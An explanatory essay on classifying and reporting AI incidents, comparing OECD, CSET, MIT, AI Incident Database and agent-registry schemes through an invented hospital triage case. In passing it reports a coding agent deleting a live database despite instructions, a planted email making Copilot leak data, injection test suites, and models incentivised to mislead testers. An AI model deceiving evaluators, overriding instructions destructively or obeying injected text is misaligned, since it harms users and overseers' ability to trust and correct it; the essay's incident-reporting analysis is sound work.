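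They were responding to New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the act requires a way for both developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. None of these items is specifically about who was harmed. The law also centres on catastrophic risks, which Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes as risks of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. A permanent impairment to one patient probably wouldn't qualify.

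Matias and Zhang add that the act gives some actors reasons not to report. They recommend making reports easier to submit and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. They also argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If so, accounts from people outside the system become more valuable.

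Affected people can't supply everything a report needs, though. The triage patient could describe her wait and her injury, but she might never learn that software had rated her. Somebody at the hospital would have to add that.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry first that naming a cause will prejudge the case. A report written on the first day might wrongly blame the triage tool, and that blame is hard to undo once people have read it. This is a good reason to be cautious about naming causes, but it doesn't justify describing the injury vaguely, because the injury is the same whoever caused it. The template from Sidhu and colleagues has a separate box for suspected causes, so a writer can be careful about the cause and still describe the injury plainly. Some prejudgment remains, since a report that mentions the nurse's decision but omits the hospital's decision to buy the tool already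 suggests that the nurse was at fault.

Legal exposure is a harder problem. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that developers have little incentive to disclose harms when doing so increases their legal and financial risks. They propose helping outsiders collect the evidence. LawAI, which studies AI law, argues for compulsory reporting of serious events that companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose. Even then, a company's lawyers will still choose the wording of its report. A compromise could be to legally protect the internal analysis of mistakes but not the basic facts about the injury and what the system did. Companies would probably resist even that, since plaintiffs often need those facts most.

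Writers can state what an AI system did without attributing intent to it. The last objection is that active verbs do attribute intent, and "The agent attacked the server" may suggest malice that nobody has shown. But people write that a car hit a pedestrian without implying that the car meant to. One classification in the AI Incident Database records the responsible entity (human, AI or other) separately from whether the act was intentional. CSET's definition of AI harm, which the same database also uses, requires a link to the system's behaviour but does not mention intent. Writers can keep verbs such as "wanted" for cases with evidence about the system's goals.

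Active verbs can also put too much blame on the machine. Bandura quotes a driver who told police that a telephone pole was approaching and that it struck his car as he tried to swerve out of its way. An AI agent can act in ways that a pole can't, so naming it is often correct, as long as the sentence also names the people who gave it access: "The agent deleted the records, using access that the operations team had given it."

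## The case for one shared classification

Plain wording helps readers of a single report. But a health ministry that wants to know how many patients AI tools injured last year has to add reports together, and the total means little unless their writers used "incident" in the same way. Supporters of a shared classification want common definitions and fields so that anyone can count incidents, compare countries and follow one kind of failure over time.

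The choice of definition can halve a count. CSET annotators have labelled part of the AI Incident Database, and the database's *CSETv1 Charts* show how many of those incidents meet CSET's definition of an AI harm. Of the 15 labelled incidents in health and social work, 7 meet it, as do 6 of the 15 in education. A journalist could report either 15 or 7 incidents in health and social work and be quoting the database correctly.

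Hoffmann and Frase (2023) observed in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository both showed steep growth but had very different totals, probably because they define harm and collect cases differently. Analysts who rely on different databases may therefore recommend different policies without being able to find out why they disagree.

Changing a definition can also distort trends. Until November 2024, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the news used "incident" for an event that might or might not lead to harm and "accident" for one that did, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. Now an incident has to involve actual harm. A chart covering both periods would combine two different quantities, so the OECD is relabelling the older entries. Perset and colleagues want countries to agree on a reporting framework before they build national systems,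 because aligning the systems afterwards would be costly and inefficient.

### What the OECD counts as an incident

The most widely borrowed definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, who drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

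- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Because the definition includes "use", a system can cause an incident while working exactly as its designers intended. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. Damage to a person's reputation falls under rights, but damage to a company's reputation falls under property, along with financial losses. An incident can happen before anyone uses the system, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on somebody's work.

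A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health or a serious form of another harm. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda call an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident, and they include both near misses and risks in a system's design or training. A car that misses a child by a few centimetres therefore gets the same label as a design flaw that has never affected anyone.

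The definitions also let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious. This was probably necessary to get many governments to accept them, but two countries could adopt them word for word and still publish counts of serious incidents that nobody can compare.

### The OECD's reporting framework

The framework turns these definitions into a form. Ten of its 29 fields appeared in at least three of the resources that Perset and colleagues examined, and they chose the rest to fill gaps. The seven mandatory fields are a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and the type of harm.

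Surprisingly, the date and the country are optional, although the framework exists partly to compare countries. So are the name of the AI system, the groups affected and the number of people hurt. A valid report could describe a physical harm without indicating whether it affected one person or a thousand. National authorities can make more fields mandatory, and will have to if they want usable statistics.

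The question about cause is better designed, because the submitter can tick several answers. The choices are:

- direct cause, meaning that a malfunction or wrong output was the main reason for the incident
- contributing factor
- failure to act, as when a fraud detector misses a suspicious payment
- overreliance and intentional misuse
- human error by a developer, operator or user
- failure to comply with legal frameworks
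- other

In the invented hospital case, a safety officer could tick "direct cause" for the AI triage tool's wrong rating and "overreliance" for the nurse who accepted it. The event would then count as both a software fault and a human error, whereas the report cited only staff error.

Overreliance and intentional misuse fall into the same category. Perset and colleagues give the examples of a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. A total for that category would combine cases where people trusted a system too much with cases where people abused one.

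There is also no box for misalignment, where an AI model acts against what its developers or users intend or would accept. "Direct cause" is the nearest, but "malfunction or erroneous output" is an odd description of an agent that competently breaks into a server. A submitter can choose "other" and explain, but anyone who later wants to count such cases will have to read everything under "other".

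### How the OECD monitor labels the news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news coverage rather than submitted forms. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day are connected to AI.

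A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one reads a summary of each remaining event and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and the monitor records the most common label. If the larger model labels the summary an incident but the models label two of the three articles hazards, the monitor records a hazard.

Another model then uses three articles from different outlets to fill in the title, summary, type of harm, severity, country and affected groups. The monitor favours outlets that rank highly in their own country. Finally, software finds the ten most similar entries in the monitor, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

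No team of volunteers could apply one set of definitions to that much news every day. The method does inherit the weaknesses of the news, though. Suppose one reporter finds an injured patient while two others rewrite the company's statement that nobody was hurt. The majority rule would turn the incident into a hazard, even though the minority had the better evidence. (A later section looks at the monitor's entry on Anthropic.)

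The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD accepts that later articles will probably become separate events. Court judgments and official investigations nearly always take longer than that, so the best account of what happened may be recorded as a second incident. The monitor also writes its summary when it adds the event, which is when journalists know least. Its methodology page puts the number of incidents and hazards at about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

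Still, a constant rule makes some new comparisons possible. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a presentation on the monitor, reports that the number of incidents is rising but their share of all AI news events is stable. This suggests that much of the increase comes from more news about AI in general. It doesn't rule out that AI has become more dangerous per use, because both numbers in the ratio are counts of news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also limits its claims to coverage. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and describes changes in each theme's share of coverage.

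### CSET's test for an AI harm

CSET takes a narrower approach. Hoffmann and Frase require four elements for an AI harm: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the event or issue and the system's behaviour. The entity can be a person, place or thing. A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, and a harm issue is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have.

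Requiring a direct link excludes some accidents in which AI was merely present. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase don't count this as an AI harm, because the train's AI played no part in the crash. They do count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because a self-driving Uber's model was poor at recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the AI had been absent or had behaved differently.

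They then separate tangible harm, which other people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they generally can't. A broken arm or lost income is tangible, while distress or a loss of trust is intangible. They make this distinction because annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others might say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

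Organisations can adapt the framework, and Hoffmann and Frase made a version for the AI Incident Database. This version covers physical injury, financial loss and physical damage, but only three intangible harms: detrimental content such as misinformation, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It has no category for psychological harm or loss of privacy. It also does not separate intangible harms that occurred from those that only might have, because the news reports in the database seldom contain enough detail.

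This version also excludes conventional statistical and rule-based formulas from its definition of AI. A shared scheme needs a boundary, but this one leaves out injuries that matter just as much to the people harmed. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function using a formula that adjusted for race and understated the risk to Black patients. It probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people, but it doesn't count as an AI harm under this definition. If the invented hospital's triage tool were a conventional scoring formula, the patient's impairment wouldn't count either.

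### CSET's reporting components

CSET later moved from analysing news to designing a form for compulsory reports. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, noted that the US had no concerted policy for collecting AI incidents. They proposed combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) compared 12 AI databases and documents, found that none covered everything they wanted, and set out what the compulsory reports should contain.

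Their list has nine components. Each incident report classifies the event as an incident or a near miss, gives the type of harm, and separates technical causes, such as a malfunction or poisoned training data, from others, such as weak governance or misuse. It includes technical documents about the system and its training data, and describes the circumstances, the people and organisations involved, and the response. It also includes an assessment of the ethical impact and a set of seven severity factors, which a later section discusses.

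To classify types of harm, Dixon and Frase chose the OECD's categories over CSET's own division into tangible and intangible harm, arguing that more descriptive categories would make the totals more useful. Since organisations usually prefer their own classifications, this choice is an encouraging sign for a shared scheme.

The proposed form would also fix the software company's report on the invented hospital, which recorded zero users affected. On this form, the company would give details of the people harmed and state whether they used the system, so the patient would appear as a non-user.

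However, CSET has not settled on a single meaning for "near miss". In one CSET paper, Dixon and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that ignores a stop sign when, luckily, no other car is at the junction. In another, published two years earlier, Hoffmann and Frase classified a car that runs a red light at an empty junction as a "harm issue" rather than a near miss, because no harm was imminent.

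The disagreement changes the count at the invented hospital, where one patient was injured and nurses corrected 40 ratings in a month. Under the OECD's definitions, the hospital had one serious incident and 40 hazards. Dixon and Frase would count 41 incidents, because they classify harm that somebody intercepted as a near miss and include near misses under "AI incident". In Hoffmann and Frase's version for the database, a near miss requires randomness, luck or atypical intervention. Correcting 40 ratings in a month is routine work for the nurses, so those 40 would be harm issues. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either one AI incident at the hospital or 41.

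### The MIT tracker

Human annotators work slowly. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), CSET had classified 214 incidents by 2024, although the database already held more than 540 in 2023. The MIT AI Incident Tracker avoids this delay by using a language model to label every incident in the database.

The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* describes the two steps in which the model works. The model first summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns labels for the cause and the kind of risk. It then rates the severity of each harm in a separate request.

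The labels for cause come from MIT's causal taxonomy, which covers responsibility, intent and whether the event happened before or after deployment. A second scheme, the domain taxonomy, sorts incidents by subject, such as discrimination or misinformation. Sidhu and colleagues count seven domains and 24 subdomains in it. Because the two taxonomies are separate, a researcher can look for misinformation that people spread deliberately without also collecting chatbots' mistakes.

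The tracker started with ten of CSET's harm categories. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that it then added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each of the 13 categories has five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The negligible level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an incident would get the same rating whether the company examined every patient and found them well or never checked.

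Classifying every incident under one scheme makes trends visible. MIT's *Incident timeline* shows that the proportion of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of those failures could still have grown, because the total number of incidents did. MIT's *Incident overview* classifies about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2% as happening before deployment. The 2% figure is weak evidence of how often models misbehave in testing, because companies don't usually publish what happens there.

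The accuracy of these trends depends on the accuracy of the labels. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared the labels with experts' judgments on ten incidents. A later section covers the accuracy of coding in general.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General schemes work least well for AI agents, because what an agent did often matters less than what it was able to do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compared the main databases and found that none consistently required information about an agent's autonomy, its tools or whether its guardrails held. The paper's own registry, published in September 2026, has 487 records and includes fields for all three. Each record needs a source and a word-for-word quotation from it, and the compilers mark as unknown anything the source doesn't establish.

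The registry distinguishes harm that a real party suffered from a demonstration that harm was possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to make any. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented any harm to a customer. Both cases are in the registry, but only the Replit case counts as realised harm.

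That distinction prevents a misreading of the records about generative AI systems that acted as agents. Realised harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant records come from researchers who reported or demonstrated a weakness, usually before it hurt anyone, while the fully autonomous records include many more real attacks and failures. The gap therefore doesn't show that autonomy makes an agent more dangerous, and Kumar and colleagues draw no conclusion about autonomy from these figures.

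A shared classification can show what tests leave out. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and in every case an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. A developer whose agent passed every InjecAgent case would not know from those results how it behaves when nobody is attacking it.

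The registry also has a category for "rogue agents", taken from a list by the software security group OWASP, which makes it easier to record an agent that misbehaves without an attacker. But it excludes deepfakes and most systems that only rank people or decide who is eligible for something, so the invented hospital's triage tool would probably be out of scope. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. That business might influence what they choose to collect.

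The biggest weakness is missing information. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how the guardrails performed. The agent's access to tools is listed as "unknown" in all 487. The compilers designed the right fields, but they had to fill them from public disclosures whose writers didn't know about those fields.

### The schemes side by side

| | OECD framework | OECD monitor | CSET taxonomy for the AI Incident Database | CSET reporting components | MIT tracker | Agent Incident Registry |
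|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | Submitted incident or hazard | Cluster of news articles | Database incident | Incident or near miss | Database incident | Event, campaign or vulnerability |
| Source | Anyone who submits a report | International news | Public reports, labelled by people | Compulsory reports, mainly from developers and deployers | The same public reports, labelled by a language model | Public disclosures with a supporting quotation |
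| Cause fields | Six links to the AI system, plus "other" | None among the main fields | Direct link to the AI's behaviour; autonomy | Technical and other factors | Who or what was responsible, intent, timing | Trigger, who acted, autonomy, guardrails |
| Harm fields | Seven types, plus "other" | Type of harm | Tangible harms and three intangible ones | The OECD's seven types | 13 types | Consequences; realised or only demonstrated |
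| Severity | Five grades, from hazard to disaster | Mostly physical: hazard, injury, death | None | Seven factors, no scale | Five levels for each type | No usable scale |
| Affected people | Groups and numbers, both optional | Groups | Who was harmed; number injured | Who was harmed; user or non-user | No separate field | Target, but no count of victims |
| Near misses | Yes, as hazards | Yes, as hazards | Yes, for tangible harm | Yes, as their own category | Yes, if the database includes them | Yes, as unrealised harm |

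The top row may be the hardest to standardise. An attack that hits one company and a campaign that hits thousands each get one record in the Agent Incident Registry. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, since there is no agreement on when one incident ends and another begins, or on how to count the same model failing in many places. Two databases could use the same definitions and categories and still report different totals, because one counts the triage tool's fault once and the other counts it at every hospital that bought it.

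### Translating instead of agreeing

Language models could make some of these disagreements matter less. The AI Incident Database's account of the MIT tracker proposes using them to relabel datasets built under different classification systems. Perset and colleagues' warning about the cost of aligning systems late is weaker if a model can reclassify thousands of old reports whenever someone improves the categories.

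Software could also translate labels directly, but it needs the schemes in machine-readable form. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that most AI risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers. They built a machine-readable vocabulary for describing AI systems and their risks, which could help organisations exchange records without all using the same form.

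Relabelling can't supply facts that nobody collected, as the registry's empty field for tools shows. So the case for agreeing early on which facts to record is much stronger than the case for agreeing early on categories. If hospitals record the date, the people hurt and the software involved, researchers can argue about the best label for years and then apply it to every report.

Agreement on definitions also matters more where laws depend on them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that incompatible definitions cause friction because definitions determine who has to do what, whereas several classifications can coexist and answer different questions.

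### Harm that builds up over many events

All these schemes work best for events that happen on a particular day to particular people. MIT acknowledges that its tracker misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers, because it rates individual incidents. CSET's version for the AI Incident Database requires a specific, potentially identifiable victim for tangible harm. Dixon and Frase leave broader systemic risks out of compulsory reporting, partly because including them could flood the system with reports.

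The OECD's definition is broader. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" partly so that many small incidents could together count as a serious one. But the OECD's monitor collects news about single events, mostly within four days, so it would miss a harm that takes years unless that harm became a news event.

A translator could gradually lose most of her clients to AI over two years without any system malfunctioning or any single event that someone would report. Employment statistics might show her loss if enough other translators had the same experience. If every country adopted the same one of these schemes, their incident figures would probably all omit her case, and comparing them would not reveal the gap.

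## The case for full narratives and several classifications

The translator who slowly loses her clients is missing from those figures because none of the schemes has a category for her case. Critics of a single shared classification expect this to keep happening, because people who fix categories in advance can only include the kinds of failure they know about or can imagine. A new kind of failure then goes into a residual category such as "other", or into whichever existing category looks closest.

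Sidhu and colleagues give the example of transformers, the type of neural network that modern chatbots use. A classification based on technical methods and written before transformers existed would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the categories solves that problem, but totals from before and after the update no longer measure the same thing.

An event forced into the wrong category is harder to find than one in "other", where readers expect a mixture. If an official reporting an AI agent's break-in ticks "direct cause" on the OECD's form, the break-in is counted as a malfunction, and nobody has a reason to check it.

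The alternative is to keep a full account of each event and let people with different questions classify it differently. If the categories turn out to be wrong, someone can reread the accounts and sort them again.

### What categories leave out

Much of this argument goes back to *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's study of how people make and use classification schemes. They argue that every category makes some things visible and hides others, so choosing categories is partly a moral and political decision. One of their main examples is the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to record causes of death. It described ways of dying in industrialised countries in more detail than those elsewhere, so an official in a poorer country could code every death correctly and still lose distinctions that mattered locally.

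Bowker and Star also discuss a classification of nursing work, whose makers wanted hospitals to recognise tasks that existing records ignored. Standard entries made the work comparable between hospitals, but they couldn't capture everything a good nurse does, and a very detailed list would also have helped managers monitor nurses. Bowker and Star conclude that a scheme can't fully achieve comparability, visibility and control at once. Designers of incident forms face much the same choice.

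Bowker and Star would keep residual categories such as "other" and "unspecified". These labels can honestly record doubt when a more precise label would make the data look more certain than they are. But people in a hurry also use "other" to avoid thinking. The total for that category therefore mixes reports of new kinds of event with reports that lacked information or were classified in haste, and readers can separate them only by using the narratives.

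"Unclear" can be the most common answer in a classification. In one set of labels on the AI Incident Database, annotators judged whether each incident caused harm or was a near miss. They chose "unclear/unknown" for 44 incidents, "harm caused" for 41 and "near miss" for 15. Anyone who calculates the share of near misses from the 56 clear cases assumes that the other 44 divide the same way.

### Reading reports instead of counting them

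Carl Macrae, a British researcher on safety in organisations, studied how airline safety investigators work. His book *Close Calls* (2014) describes how they treat a minor event as a clue to a risk that the airline has misunderstood. They compare it with earlier events and look for details that don't fit what they thought they knew, so one unusual report can matter more to them than many familiar ones.

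In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Macrae argued that hospitals had copied the idea of reporting systems from aviation but put too much effort into collecting large numbers of reports and too little into investigating them. The totals also can't measure safety reliably, for the same reason that NASA's can't.

Suppose that the nurses in the invented hospital had written a sentence or two about each of the 40 ratings they corrected. The safety committee would learn only the number of corrections from a count, but somebody who read the reports might notice that many of the patients had answered the triage questions through an interpreter, and ask whether the AI tool handles translated answers badly. The form probably wouldn't have had a box for interpreters, because nobody had suspected that they mattered.

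Reading full narratives takes time and skill, though, and people can find a pattern in almost any 40 of them. Before blaming the tool, the committee would have to find out how many of the hospital's other patients used interpreters, and how often the tool rated those patients correctly. Macrae's approach is good at raising such questions, but the hospital still needs counts to answer them.

### How the AI Incident Database applies this

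The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The AI doesn't have to be the main cause. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The triage patient's injury counts under that test even if the nurse also made a mistake. The database separately classifies hazards that haven't yet led to an event as "issues", such as a weakness that researchers have demonstrated only in a laboratory.

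Under this definition, if a chatbot goes offline and thousands of users complain, editors leave the event out unless the outage had a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care. Editors also work from a growing set of rules instead of one fixed test because, according to the AI Incident Database, computer scientists and philosophers still disagree about what counts as AI.

One incident can have many source documents. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, Atherton and McGregor want the regulator's notice filed under the original incident. The OECD's monitor may instead record a late article as a new event. Editors must also keep each source's wording, so readers can compare the company's account with a journalist's and see what the editors' short summary left out.

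The rules for titles match the wording to the evidence. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit, and keep the word after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, they state it directly. If a company admits an event but disputes its cause, they state the event and hedge only the cause. This seems a good answer to the worry that plain wording prejudges a case, because editors can hedge a disputed fact without casting doubt on the others.

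Editors also replace uninformative "Unknown" tags. If the sources establish that somebody ran a scam but not who, the editor changes the tag to "scammers". If even the role is uncertain, the editor leaves the field blank. This keeps meaningless tags out of the totals, but a later reader can't tell whether the sources lacked the information or nobody looked for it. Editors can explain such choices in an optional notes field.

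McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the AI Incident Database offers no single canonical truth, because reasonable people can have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. The database therefore hosts several classification schemes, currently including CSET's and MIT's. Contributors are responsible for their own schemes, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*.

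The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) rejects classification schemes that largely duplicate an existing one and asks for categories that describe events without blaming the parties involved. It must still allow schemes to record who did what, since MIT's labels already record whether a human or an AI was the main cause.

### Goals, Methods and Failures

Outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed, but experts can often make a good guess. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), another of the database's schemes, lets them record the guess without presenting it as fact. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor have annotators record what the system was for, then the technology it used, and finally the technical causes of the failure. News reports nearly always make the purpose clear, but they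 often omit the technology, and inferring the cause usually takes expertise.

In one worked example, an annotator classifies the case of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator labels the goal "translation" and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". The annotator infers likely causes from those incidents and from what experts know about translation software. The news reports add that Facebook had recently moved to neural networks and that Arabic's many dialects are hard for such software. The annotator ends up with two causes, "distributional bias" (roughly, skewed training data) and "limited training data".

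Every label is marked either "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "known" means almost certain and "potential" means probable, which is stronger than the word suggests. Annotators attach the passages that support each label and can explain their reasoning. The page lists "generalization failure", where a system performs poorly in situations unlike its training, as a known cause of 68 incidents and a potential cause of 24. A researcher who needs firm cases can use only the 68, and add the other 24 when looking for leads.

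In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor labelled, about 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% were "potential". Accepting only known labels would have lost about half the information, while recording both kinds without distinguishing them would have made the potential ones look too certain. The incidents had an average of 3.78 technical causes each, so a form with room for only one would have left out most of them.

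Annotators can also add a new tag when an incident doesn't fit the existing ones. This is the most direct answer to the problem of "other", although two annotators may invent different names for the same failure. Looking up similar incidents carries another risk, because later annotators may treat an early wrong guess as a precedent and repeat it. Somebody can at least trace the mistake back through the recorded reasons.

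GMF covers only technical causes. A scammer's deepfake tool may work as its maker intended, leaving no technical failure to label. In the triage case, GMF could describe what was wrong with the software but not the hospital's decision to rely on it.

### Events that don't fit neatly into one record

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth and four colleagues, draws on more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 source reports. It describes four patterns that editors find difficult, and many incidents show more than one.

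Some events have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues couldn't establish when the algorithm entered the process, and the end of the harm is equally hard to date because many children went into foster care. An editor who records the scandal as one incident hides its size, but recording each family's case as a separate incident hides the common cause.

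Other events repeat. One car model may brake suddenly on many motorways, and the news reports often lack the details needed to tell the crashes apart. A chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands even if it seldom makes mistakes. To handle such repeats, the database uses the term "variant" for a distinct event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a known incident. For influence campaigns, Atherton and McGregor allow one record for the whole campaign and another for a notable event within it. This helps people who want to find either, but a researcher who adds up the records will count some harm twice.

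Harm to society is even harder to classify. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It's unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but the effect on public debate could be serious. The database includes the case, though Paeth and colleagues admit that such incidents are perhaps the hardest to compare with others. Under the more cautious 2026 editorial rules, statistical patterns count as issues rather than incidents if no one can identify particular events.

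The last pattern is uncertainty about the facts. Even a developer may have no logs, or the logs may have been destroyed. Calling the AI a cause also implies that the harm wouldn't have happened without it, and logs can't fully settle that. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect uncertainty to remain even if laws require reporting.

The database's methods for recording that uncertainty are uneven:

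- For causes, GMF separates known from potential.
- For the extent of harm, CSET's labels separate actual from possible harm, but only if the harm is tangible.
- For severity, the database's own fields have no grade at all. The MIT tracker's severity grades come with a confidence rating, as the AI Incident Database describes, but that rating covers the analysis of the whole incident.

A reader can find out how sure an annotator was about a software fault, but often can't find out how sure anyone was of the number and severity of injuries.

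### Several labels for one event in aviation

Aviation has a fixed list of occurrence categories but avoids forcing each event into one of them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a US group of industry and government, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintain this common list, which includes runway excursions, bird strikes, loss of control in flight and engine failure.

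An investigator can assign as many categories as apply. If an engine fails and the crew then loses control of the aircraft, the accident counts under both headings. An engineer studying engines and a trainer studying loss of control will both find it, and they don't have to agree on which category is the main one. The scheme also separates "other", for events that fit no category, from "unknown", for events that investigators have too little information to classify, so a growing number under "other" is a sign that the list needs new categories.

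Giving an accident several classifications has a small drawback. The category counts add up to more than the number of accidents, so analysts can't add them together to get the total or treat them as shares of a whole.

The OECD's reporting form already allows several answers about cause, but many labels for AI incidents still allow only one. MIT's language model, for example, currently has to choose one of seven risk domains for each incident. In its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, MIT considers having the model score how relevant each domain is instead.

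If nobody anticipated a kind of event when writing the list, it can only be classified as "other", even when reports allow multiple labels. This is less of a problem for aviation than for AI, because the ways an aircraft can crash change slowly.

### What several classifications cost

One objection to using several classification schemes is that a database may not finish applying any of them. Sidhu and colleagues observe that nobody has applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the whole AI Incident Database. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, GMF's labels covered only 188 incidents, fewer than CSET's, and each scheme covered less than a third of the total. Anyone studying which technical failures lead to which harms could use only the incidents with both sets of labels, which numbered at most 188.

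The objection is a little too strong. McGregor reported in 2021 that Georgetown students had used CSET's first scheme to label every incident then in the database. MIT says its tracker's language model has since classified every incident, although the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists labels for only 988. The latest incident at the end of July 2026 was number 1618, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*.

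The gaps also have more to do with a shortage of people than with the number of schemes. Pittaras and McGregor estimated that an incident takes three to five minutes to label once suitable tags exist, and 20 to 30 if the annotator has to create them. At five minutes each, 1,618 incidents would take about 135 hours, or less than a month of one person's work. Hard cases would take longer, but a modestly funded team could label them all under several schemes.

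The main reply, from Sidhu and colleagues, is that these schemes are compatible. GMF and MIT's causal taxonomy classify why an incident happened, while CSET's taxonomy and MIT's list of risk domains classify the harm. The triage patient's case can be a physical injury in one scheme and a generalization failure in another. A health ministry would count the injury, the software company's engineers would count the generalization failure, and nothing is lost by recording both.

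This reply is convincing for schemes that classify different things. It is much weaker for two schemes that classify the same thing but give different results, as when the invented hospital had either one AI incident or 41, depending on the definition. Readers then have to know which scheme produced each number before comparing them. Under the database's policy, new schemes should "ideally" be mappable to other major ones, which leaves contributors free to skip the work. Requiring the mapping for schemes that classify the same thing would restore much of the lost comparability, and editors could still keep the full accounts and add new categories later.

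## Whether wording changes how readers judge an event

People who classify incidents usually work from someone else's wording. Supporters of neutral wording worry that readers will judge a nurse too harshly if the report presents her as the cause. Others prefer plain wording because they worry that leaving an organisation out of the report will make readers too lenient towards it. Both groups assume that phrasing changes readers' judgments even when the facts stay the same, and psychologists have tested that assumption directly.

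### The restaurant fire

The best-known test is *How much for a transitive?* (2010), by the Stanford psychologists Fausey and Boroditsky. They gave 236 students a short story in which Mrs. Smith's napkin lands on a candle as she gets up from dinner, and the fire spreads to the tablecloth and then the carpet. In one version she is the subject of the important verbs ("she toppled the candle"), while in the other the subjects are things such as the candle ("the candle toppled"). Both versions mention her and describe the same events.

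Students who read that she toppled the candle rated her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 in the other group. They also wanted her to pay more of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, $935 compared with $689. Each gap is about half a standard deviation, so the average reader of the first version blamed her more than roughly 70% of the other group did.

In another study, 179 students also learned that an independent panel had rated Mrs. Smith's blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. On average, they wanted her to pay $426 at the lowest rating and $974 at the highest. The wording still added $153, more than a quarter of that difference. A regulator who sets a penalty after someone else has decided who was at fault is in a similar position.

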